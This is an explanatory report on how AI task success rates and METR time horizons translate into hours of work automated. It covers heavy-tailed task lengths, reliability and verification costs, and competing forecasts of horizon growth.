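# Heavy-tailed effort and forecasting automation from AI task success rates

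## Counting tasks and counting hours

A task success rate is the percentage of tasks in an evaluation that an AI system completes to a stated standard. Forecasters use these rates, and measures built on them, to estimate how much human work AI could take over in an occupation, in the whole economy or in AI research.

Estimating how much work an AI system can automate from its success rate is difficult because the rate counts every task equally, however long it takes. Suppose an engineer has ten tasks in a forty-hour week. Nine take an hour each and the tenth takes 31 hours. An AI system that completes the nine short tasks and fails at the long one has a success rate of 90%, but it has done only nine hours of the work, or 22.5%. If all ten tasks had taken four hours each, the same success rate would have covered 36 hours.

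Telling the two weeks apart requires an hours-weighted share, in which each task counts in proportion to its length. The hours-weighted share that AI can do is usually written α. The remaining human share, 1 − α, is 77.5% in the engineer's lopsided week and 10% in the even one.

### Task length and time horizon

A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Much current forecasting relies on measurements of task length by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed professionals on tasks of very different lengths. Picking the shell script out of four file names takes about three seconds, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. AI systems succeed less often as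 tasks get longer, and the curve fitted to this decline is called the success curve. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its success curve falls to a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, though people often take it for the period an AI system can work unattended. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times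 shorter than 50% horizons. METR's test suite has begun to run out of long tasks. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

The forecast also depends on what counts as one task. METR treats a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A long task is one that can't be split so easily, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A forecaster who divides a forty-hour project into forty one-hour steps will find no long tasks, and will conclude that a system with a horizon of a few hours can do nearly all of it. That conclusion is justified only if the steps can be done separately, and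 if dividing the project and combining the results takes little work.

### From a share of tasks to a share of hours

Statisticians call the difference between the two counts size bias. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) introduces it with the example of a passenger waiting for a bus. Someone who arrives at the stop at a random time is more likely to arrive during a long gap between buses than the proportion of long gaps would suggest, because a long gap takes up more of the day than a short one. Similarly, someone who visits an office at a random time will tend to find people in the middle of long tasks.

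Arratia and colleagues show that, for any distribution of task lengths, tasks longer than some length T make up at least as large a share of total hours as they do of the number of tasks. So if a system does the short tasks and fails at the long ones, the share of tasks it completes can overstate the share of hours those tasks take, but never understate it.

The size of the overstatement depends on how widely task lengths vary. A common model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of task length follows the bell curve. On that scale, twice the median length and half the median length are equally far from the middle. The distribution has two parameters, the median m and the spread σ_T. With a median of one hour and a spread of 1.5, about two-thirds of tasks take between 13 minutes and four and a half hours.

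Write Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The share of tasks shorter than T is

Φ((ln T − ln m) / σ_T).

To count hours, weight each task by its length. If y is the logarithm of task length, the bell curve has the shape exp(−(y − ln m)² / 2σ_T²), and weighting by length multiplies this by exp(y). Completing the square turns the product into exp(−(y − ln m − σ_T²)² / 2σ_T²) times a constant. The constant equals the average task length, so dividing by that average removes it. What remains is a bell curve of the same width with its center moved to the right by σ_T². The share of hours in tasks shorter than T is therefore

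Φ((ln T − ln m − σ_T²) / σ_T).

*Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) gives an equivalent result, that weighting a log-normal distribution by size has the same effect as multiplying every value in it by exp(σ_T²).

Suppose a job's median task lasts one hour, and an AI system can do every task under eight hours but none longer. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08 and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so with a spread of 1.5 the system can do Φ(2.08 / 1.5), or 92%, of the tasks. Those tasks account for Φ((2.08 − 2.25) / 1.5), or 45%, of the hours. Of a thousand such tasks, the 917 short ones take about 1,400 hours in total, and the other 83 take about 1,680 hours, or some 20 hours each.

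A modest change in the spread changes the answer a great deal, though the median task still takes an hour:

| Spread σ_T | Average task length | Share of tasks under 8 hours | Share of hours in those tasks | Half of all hours lie in tasks longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 hours | 98% | 86% | 2.7 hours |
| 1.5 | 3.1 hours | 92% | 45% | 9.5 hours |
| 2 | 7.4 hours | 85% | 17% | 55 hours |

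Because of the shift by σ_T², covering a given share of hours takes a horizon exp(σ_T²) times longer than covering the same share of tasks. With a spread of 1.5, a system needs a horizon of 6.8 hours to cover 90% of tasks and 65 hours to cover 90% of hours. With a spread of 2, the figures are 13 hours and about 709 hours, and the latter is more than four months of full-time work.

The sharp cut at eight hours is a simplification, since real success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose instead that the 50% horizon is eight hours and the 80% horizon is one fifth as long, a ratio within the range Kwa and colleagues found. With a spread of 1.5, the system then succeeds at about 80% of tasks instead of 92%, because it now fails at some short ones. But its successes still cover about 47% of the hours, almost the same as before, because it also completes a few of the long tasks, each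 of which takes many hours.

The same arithmetic applies to planning software projects. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson models the overrun ratio, which is actual time divided by estimated time, as log-normal. If seven tasks each have a median of one week, and three have a spread of 0.5, three a spread of 1 and one a spread of 2, the expected total is 15.7 weeks. The task with a spread of 2 accounts for 7.4 of those weeks. The spread here describes uncertainty about how long one task will take, whereas σ_T describes differences between tasks, but in both cases a few large values pull the average far above the median.

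METR's own task suite shows a similar imbalance. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examined 96 tasks from the suite that people had completed while being timed. Three-quarters took under 1.3 hours, while the 15 tasks that took more than four hours accounted for 74% of the total time. METR built these tasks to test AI systems, so the figures don't show how people's working time is divided among tasks over a year.

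### Pareto tails and the two indices

A distribution has a heavy tail if rare, very large values make up much of the total. A log-normal with a wide spread fits that description, but its tail eventually thins out faster than a Pareto tail. In a Pareto tail that starts at length T₀, the share of tasks longer than T is (T/T₀)^(−a), where a is the count tail index. A smaller a means more very long tasks. Similarly, the share of working hours in tasks longer than T falls as T^(−k), where k is the hours tail index.

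For an exact Pareto tail, k = a − 1. If tasks are sorted into bands that each cover one doubling of length (one to two hours, two to four, and so on), each band has 2^(−a) times as many tasks as the band before it. Those tasks are twice as long, so the band has 2^(1−a) times as many hours. Doubling T therefore multiplies the hours in tasks longer than T by the same factor, 2^(−(a−1)), so the tail index for hours is a − 1. Integration gives the same result, because the hours in tasks longer than T are proportional to the integral of x · x^(−a−1) from T upward, which is T^(1−a) / (a − 1).

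If a is 1.5, then among tasks longer than the starting length, those more than ten times that length make up 3% of the tasks and 32% of the hours. The hours become even more concentrated in the longest tasks as a approaches 1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* calculates that the richest fifth of Americans would hold about 86% of the country's wealth, for which a is about 1.1. If task lengths followed the same law, the longest fifth of tasks would take about 86% of the hours.

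The formula breaks down at a = 1, where every band holds as many hours as the one before and the total over endless bands is infinite. Below 1, each band holds more hours than the last. In both cases task length has no finite average, so a share of total hours can't be calculated. *Power-laws in economy and finance* describes the equivalent economy, in which a few individuals hold a finite fraction of all wealth however large the population grows. Real tasks do end, because people retire and managers cancel projects. In practice, an index of 1 or less means that the total depends on where the records stop, and that one more very large project could greatly change any average taken from them.

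The two indices are easy to confuse, and doing so can greatly change a forecast. With a = 1.5, doubling the time horizon removes 29% of the hours that lay beyond it. Using the count index in place of the hours index would give 65%. In real samples, the two indices do not differ by exactly one. For METR's timed tasks above four hours, Tadepalli estimates a count index of 1.74 and an hours index of 1.31, in a sample that stops at 18.5 hours.

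### Capability, hours saved and jobs

So far this report has discussed capability, meaning which tasks an AI system can do and how many hours people now spend on them. Forecasters often infer labor saved from capability, and changes in jobs from labor saved, as if all three were the same quantity.

Labor saved is usually smaller than capability suggests, because people must instruct the system, check its output and redo what it got wrong. Suppose an eight-hour task has a 50% chance of success, and instructing and checking take two hours. If a failed attempt is worthless, the expected saving is four hours minus two, which is two hours, or a quarter of the task. If instructing and checking took four hours, the expected saving would be zero. For this reason METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its own measure, warns that a 50% horizon does not mean people can delegate every task shorter than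 that horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors do serious damage or are hard to spot. METR also argues that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. To estimate time saved from a horizon, researchers would need to record how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand.

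Success rates can also understate the time saved, because a system may draft part of a task it cannot finish. Still, treating horizons as a measure of labor saved can overstate the savings. The research group Epoch AI notes that most emails take less than an hour to write and that AI systems passed a one-hour horizon on METR's tasks some time ago, yet billions of people still write emails as part of their daily work.

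Effects on jobs and output are even harder to infer from task success rates. METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. METR's tasks resemble what a newcomer could do in eight hours without an established employee's background knowledge. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear goals that a computer can score, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade.

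Even an accurate figure for hours saved does not determine the effect on output. Suppose that, in the earlier job with a spread of 1.5, AI does its 45% of the hours instantly and at no cost. If the job needs its tasks in fixed proportions, workers can move all their time to the remaining 55%, and output per worker can rise at most 1.8-fold. A calculation based on the 8% of tasks left, rather than the hours, would give a twelvefold rise. The gain can be larger if more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the spread σ_T). When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the others. Whether the employer then sells more or employs fewer people depends on demand for the product, which a success rate does not measure.

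### Three views of the remaining work

On one view, people will still do most of the work even when AI success rates are high, because most of the hours go into long, difficult tasks at which AI still fails. On another, the time horizon keeps doubling, and each doubling lets AI take over a substantial part of the remaining work. On a third, the least automated tasks limit the gains, so output can grow only as fast as people get through the work that AI cannot do, however cheap everything else becomes.

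These views are more compatible than their supporters sometimes allow. Someone who expects steady doubling can accept the 45% figure and argue that it will soon change. The supporters disagree about four questions of fact. How heavy is the tail of real working hours, and does it thin out like a log-normal or a Pareto distribution? Does the time a task takes a person predict whether AI will fail at it, or are some short tasks hard to automate and some long ones easy? Does success on clean, automatically scored tests carry over to ordinary work? And when machines take over part of a job, do the remaining hours shrink, stay the same or fill up with new tasks?

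## The view that high success rates leave most work to people

Long tasks are one reason a high success rate might leave most work to people. Those who hold this view argue that the rate also overstates automation on short tasks, where AI looks strongest. Ramez Naam makes a similar case by comparing charts of AI progress with company data, and the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI's economic effect will be small. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains the reasoning step by step, starting with email.

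### Why AI has not taken over email

Ho wrote *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025) when the best AI system's 50% horizon had reached about an hour. People still wrote their own emails, which Ho took as evidence that AI could not really do most hour-long tasks. Ho grants that some people underuse AI, but gives more weight to what the one-hour figure leaves out.

Horizons outside software can be much shorter than those METR measures. In OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, the median task takes people 112 seconds. People succeed at about 73% of the tasks, while the best AI system in May 2025 succeeded at a little over 40%. Thomas Kwa of METR agreed in a comment that horizons and their growth rates vary a lot between fields. But Kwa predicted that benchmarks closer to economic output would be harder by a constant factor and improve at similar rates, in which case the added difficulty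 would only delay automation.

The horizon also shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. Raising the requirement from 50% to 80%, or from odds of 1:1 to 4:1, cut the best system's horizon from an hour to about 15 minutes. If the odds of success remain inversely proportional to task length, requiring 99% success, or odds of 99:1, would cut the horizon to about a hundredth of an hour, which is less than a minute.

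Ho calls this a naive extrapolation and is unsure what success rate ordinary work requires. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons confidently even at a 95% success rate. People fail too. METR's human testers completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, although many lacked the expertise or gave up early because of how METR paid them.

Finally, Ho argues that real tasks come bundled with other tasks and depend on information that benchmarks supply in advance. To answer an email about a possible job, an AI system would need to know whether Ho wants the job and when Ho is free. To follow up on a conversation between two people, it would need to know what they discussed. Giving it access to a calendar is easy, but recording office conversations raises privacy and security problems.

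An OpenAI experiment with *GDPval*, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, supports the point about context. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by leaving out details such as where to find the relevant data. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Ho's attempt to hand over the job

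By February 2026, the leading 50% time horizons had reached five to seven hours, and GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Ho then tried to hand over three real tasks to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

| Task | Result | When Ho gave AI an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
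| Write an article from supplied survey data | A readable draft with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Ho put each task's chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 at 10% or less. The article still failed after two rounds of feedback with about forty comments. Moving an article between websites is dull work that takes Ho about two hours, but one AI agent could not reliably copy and paste the text. Ho notes that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, though they have grown at about the same rate.

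Ho's emphasis shifted between the two essays from why AI had not automated short tasks to what people would do once it had. Ho expected AI to manage all three tasks within a few years, but did not expect to be out of a job by then, because other work would become the bottleneck. For instance, if AI wrote better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. This was one person's judgment of three tasks, and newer systems have since overtaken the ones Ho used, so the failures Ho described may be out of date.

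### What each extra nine costs

Engineers had a version of the reliability argument long before Ho. They count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how makers of silicon wafers have struggled to add nines to the purity of their crystals, and web-hosting companies to their servers' uptime. Kelly writes that, according to workplace folklore, each nine takes as much work as the one before, while some technologists say it takes ten times as much.

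Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, applied the argument to AI on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, estimating that Tesla had gained two or three nines in about five years. Karpathy limited the claim to work in which failure does serious harm. That includes production software, where one mistake can expose millions of people's records, but excludes much casual programming.

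A simple model of AI failure gives the same pattern. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. If H is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length T is then

(1/2)^(T/H).

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Setting the expression equal to a required success rate q and solving for T gives a horizon of H × ln q / ln 0.5. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each further nine in the required success rate divides the horizon by about ten. A tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, so at the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025, each further nine would take about two more years.

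In this model, requiring reliability delays automation by a fixed period but does not prevent it. The limited measurements by Kwa and colleagues are consistent with this, since 80% horizons doubled every 204 days and 50% horizons every 207 days.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate and concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task proceeds. This strengthens the reliability argument, because a system that fails mostly at the start does worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. When the risk falls, the usual formula for the chance of success is exp(−(T/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ is below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading systems. With those values, the 99% horizon is between 1/110 and 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon,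 and each further nine of reliability takes between two and just over three years at the same doubling time.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also points out that the same curve would appear if the risk were constant within each task but some tasks were harder than others. In that case, a system may already be very reliable at some tasks, and an employer who can identify them could use it for those tasks without waiting for it to become more reliable overall.

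### The cost of checking

The earlier example of an eight-hour task, in which instructing and checking used up half of the expected saving, is one case of a general formula. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an AI system succeeds at it with probability p, and checking the result takes a fraction v of T. The person spends vT hours checking every attempt. With probability 1 − p the attempt has failed, and the person does the task from scratch in T hours. If instructing the system takes no time, the expected saving is

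T − vT − (1 − p)T = (p − v)T.

For a ten-hour task with p = 0.8, the AI system saves seven hours if checking takes a tenth of the task's length (v = 0.1) and three hours if it takes half (v = 0.5). If v is larger than p, using the system wastes time. Even a system that never failed would save only five of the ten hours at v = 0.5 if people kept checking its work.

Patwardhan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to GDPval. Their experts needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt, so v was 0.27. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred it to the expert's only 39% of the time. If experts reviewed every attempt and redid the ones that fell short, they would finish just 1.12 times as fast as without AI. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, they would be slower than working alone.

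The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's losing work rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only that share, they would be about 2.2 times as fast, according to the same formula.

People have to check every attempt because they can't tell in advance which ones will fail. Take a hundred ten-hour tasks, with p = 0.8 and v = 0.5. If people knew which 20 the system would fail, they could do those by hand, accept the other 80 unchecked and save 800 of the 1,000 hours. Without that knowledge, they spend 500 hours checking and 200 redoing the failed tasks, so they save only 300. Raising the success rate to 99% would increase the saving to 490 hours, still far less than the 800 they could save at 80% if they knew which tasks would fail.

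People could in principle use an AI system's confidence in its own work to identify its likely failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 rate their confidence after each task. In simulated customer service, recent models' ratings generally separated successes from failures better than older models' did. On GAIA, a benchmark of web research and other multi-step tasks, the ratings had not noticeably improved, and some of the newest models did worse. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a system that fails unpredictably at one task in ten may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without a person reviewing its work.

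People can check less as errors become rarer, and at some point they can stop. Lijo (2026) calculates that point in *Counting the Bandages*. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it loses ten hours. If there is an error, the first minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that level, each extra nine in the success rate saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft.

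But someone has to establish that the error rate is so low. At an error rate q, the chance that k drafts contain no errors is (1 − q)^k, which falls to 5% when k is about 3/q. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, people would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

The effort that AI saves may also increase suddenly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it and check the result, or delegate it without checking. A tiny difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can change which option is best, so two similar workers with the same AI system may delegate very different amounts of work.

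### Retries, repairs and automatic checks

The formula (p − v)T assumes one attempt, a complete redo after failure and a human checker. Critics of the view question all three.

Retries take little computing time. If each new attempt has the same chance of success, a person who keeps trying will need 1/p attempts on average and save an average of (1 − v/p)T hours. With p = 0.8 and v = 0.5, retrying saves 3.75 hours on a ten-hour task, compared with three hours for a single attempt. On GDPval, retries raise the speedup with GPT-5 from 1.12 to 1.39. The benefit is small because a person still has to check each attempt. There is no benefit when the model keeps failing, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours.

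Repairing a failed attempt can save more time than redoing the task. If a repair takes a fraction r of the original task, the saving becomes (1 − v − (1 − p)r)T. With p = 0.8, v = 0.5 and r = 0.25, it is 4.5 hours out of ten. Lijo recalculates the GDPval result for repair times ranging from zero to a complete redo and gets speedups from 1.12 to 3.56. The upper figure doesn't depend on the success rate, because when repairs take no time, experts spend time only on reviewing and waiting for the model. But to Ho, rewriting the article seemed easier than fixing Claude's draft.

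Automatic checking is the most serious challenge to the argument, because it can bring the human share of v close to zero. The clearest example is software, where tests can often show whether a program works. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will have 50% horizons of years to decades, but 90% horizons of only hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas.

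AI systems can also check one another, but the checker needs a good estimate of how often the other system is wrong. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs against company filings, with errors planted in some of the briefs. When the reviewer was told the true error rate and that rate was 10% or more, it checked every line and missed no errors. When the true rate was 30% but it was told 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. In another part of the experiment, a small AI model wrote 140 briefs and made no errors. Review added nothing there, but Lijo knew that only because every brief had been audited.

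Where people still have to check AI work, the checking may limit how much of that work anyone can use. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a company's staff can't review more code just because its AI agents write more. But companies may decide not to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of having people verify the result, which pushes companies to use AI output unchecked. People would then do less of the work even though the AI systems still made mistakes, and someone would have to find and fix those mistakes later.

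## The view that longer time horizons steadily absorb the remaining work

Heavy tails, messy real-world tasks and demands for reliability all raise the time horizon an AI system needs before it can take over a job. People who expect steady automation accept this but reply that the horizon is growing exponentially. If a job needs a horizon ten times longer than a test suggests, AI takes over the job 3.3 doublings later. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a delay of one year.

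The tail of long tasks adds a similar delay. In the earlier log-normal example with a spread of 1.5, the horizon must be nearly ten times as long to cover 90% of hours as to cover 90% of tasks. At the recent pace, it grows that much in just under a year. With a spread of 2, it has to grow about 55-fold, which takes about 21 months. On this view, people can still be left with most of the hours when the success rate is high, but only for a short time.

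### From a horizon to a share of work

Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, turned this reasoning into a formula in October 2026. Tadepalli wanted to know how fast AI was taking over AI research, as one input to a model of whether AI progress could become self-sustaining. No public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore inferred the automated share from the time horizon, using four assumptions:

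- A task's difficulty is the time a human expert needs to complete it.
- An AI system with a time horizon of h can do every task up to that length and no task beyond it.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes.
- Above some length h₀, the hours have a Pareto tail with an hours tail index of k.

Under these assumptions, the remaining human share is the share of hours in tasks longer than h. If F̄₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀, then for any horizon above h₀

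1 − α = F̄₀(h/h₀)^(−k).

Each doubling of h multiplies the right-hand side by 2^(−k), however long the horizon already is, so it automates the same fraction of the remaining work, 1 − 2^(−k). Tadepalli estimated an hours index k of 1.31 from METR's timed tasks, which makes the fraction about 60%. If people still did half the work, one doubling would leave them 20%, a second 8% and a third 3%.

Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln(1 − α) = −k ln h plus a constant. The remaining share therefore shrinks k times as fast as the horizon grows:

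g_α = k·g_h,

where g_h is the horizon's continuous growth rate and g_α is the rate at which the remaining share shrinks. Tadepalli uses METR's estimate that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which makes g_h 1.93 per year. Multiplying by 1.31 gives a g_α of 2.53, and after a year at that rate e^(−2.53), or 8%, of the original remaining share is left.

The decline is faster with the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months. The horizon then doubles 3.3 times a year, which makes it ten times longer, and the remaining human share of the work falls by about 95%, for example from 50% to 2.4%. These figures depend on Tadepalli's assumptions, and nobody has observed such a fall in any occupation.

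The result depends on the tail. Tadepalli's range for k runs from 0.52 to 1.87, depending on the data and where the tail begins. The table compares that range with two log-normal distributions. In both cases, the median task takes one hour and the horizon starts at eight hours.

| Distribution of task lengths | Remaining work automated by the first doubling | Remaining work automated in a year |
|---|---|---|
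| Pareto tail, k = 0.52 | 30% | 70% |
| Pareto tail, k = 1.31 | 60% | 95% |
| Pareto tail, k = 1.87 | 73% | 99% |
| Log-normal, spread of 1.5 | 33% | 86% |
| Log-normal, spread of 2 | 12% | 49% |

With a log-normal distribution, each doubling of the time horizon automates a larger fraction of the remaining work than the one before, because the tail thins out. At a spread of 1.5, the first doubling removes one-third of the remaining hours and the third doubling removes half. Even with the widest distribution in the table, which is the least favorable to this view, the remaining human share falls from 83% to 42% in a year.

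The sharp threshold makes the decline look faster than a realistic success curve would. On the gradual curve used earlier, the 80% horizon is one fifth as long as the 50% horizon h, and the odds of failing a task of length T are (T/h)^0.86. Doubling h cuts the chance of failure on any one task by at most 45%, so it removes at most 45% of the hours in tasks at which the system fails, whatever the distribution of task lengths. A year of 3.6-month doublings could remove at most 86% of those hours. That is still a very rapid decline, but it leaves nearly three times as much work as the sharp threshold does.

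### How forecasts of the horizon have fared

The argument depends on the horizon continuing to grow, and forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated its growth. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of little more than two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress had sped up somewhat, with a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 compared with 185 in 2024, but had not made a very large jump.

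Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made the opposite mistake. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster than the trend, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. About five weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

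That measurement was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the recent pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave weight to the results on individual tasks rather than taking the 12 hours literally. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that their horizon would exceed 100 hours by then.

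In November 2026 METR published new measurements by Kinniment and colleagues, using a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying reporting by The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours, the horizon has reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast but not the 100 hours Cotra guessed in March. The comparison is rough because the test suite changed, but growth from five hours to 40 is three doublings in about a year, close to the trend. The growth is clearest where a computer can check the answer. Models remain weaker on work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable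 Tasks* (2026).

Doubling times are also easier to estimate than horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This helps Tadepalli's argument, because g_α = k·g_h uses the horizon's growth rate and not its level. For the same reason, 50% and 80% horizons give the same rate as long as both keep doubling at the same pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest human testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

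Time horizons may not keep growing at the same rate, especially if past growth came from an input that companies can't keep increasing. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a score) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. While that share is small, companies can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total spending, but not indefinitely. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year.

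Tadepalli attributes 46% of horizon growth to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power for training. If that computing power stopped growing and nothing else changed, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to nearly eight months. At k = 1.31, the remaining human share would then fall by 75% in a year instead of 95%.

### Why growth might be faster than exponential

An AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system arrives, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially. In Tadepalli's formula, the remaining share stays above zero while the horizon is finite, but under this kind of growth it could reach zero on a particular date.

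The argument doesn't establish when the faster growth would start. Cotra gives a reason to expect it once horizons reach several weeks, because long tasks are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but on a month-long project one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system. Cotra suspects that many software projects lasting several months are made up of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents assigning the work and others doing it.

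This would also weaken the argument from heavy tails, because the hours a company records under one enormous project would belong to many shorter tasks.

Cotra thinks dividing up a project this way probably won't fully work, because people benefit from an unwritten understanding of the whole project. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. But even then, AI would need a two-month horizon instead of a six-month one, which it would reach about 1.6 doublings, or less than six months, sooner.

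AI could also speed up the research that lengthens its own time horizon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human researchers to 2027, largely because of evidence that AI is already speeding up such research at Anthropic.

Small changes in the doubling time matter a great deal. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings take 3.6 months, then 3.24, then 2.92 and so on, and the sum of this endless series is 3.6/0.1, or 36 months. The horizon would become infinite in three years. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, the horizon would keep growing but would always remain finite. Starting from 40 hours, the horizon after two years would be:

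| Change in each doubling time | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|
| 10% longer | About 1,600 hours, or ten months of full-time work |
| None | About 4,100 hours, or two years |
| 10% shorter | About 55,000 hours, or 27 years |

We can't yet tell from the measurements which row is right. Doubling times have fallen from about 210 days over the long run to 135 in 2025 and about 110 in the latest estimate, as one would expect if growth were faster than exponential. But a single increase in pace around 2024, followed by steady growth, could produce much the same figures with some measurement error. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date.

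A forecast of faster growth also did badly in 2025. After tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's scores in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, a reader compared them with the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. On that curve, the 80% horizon reaches four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes.

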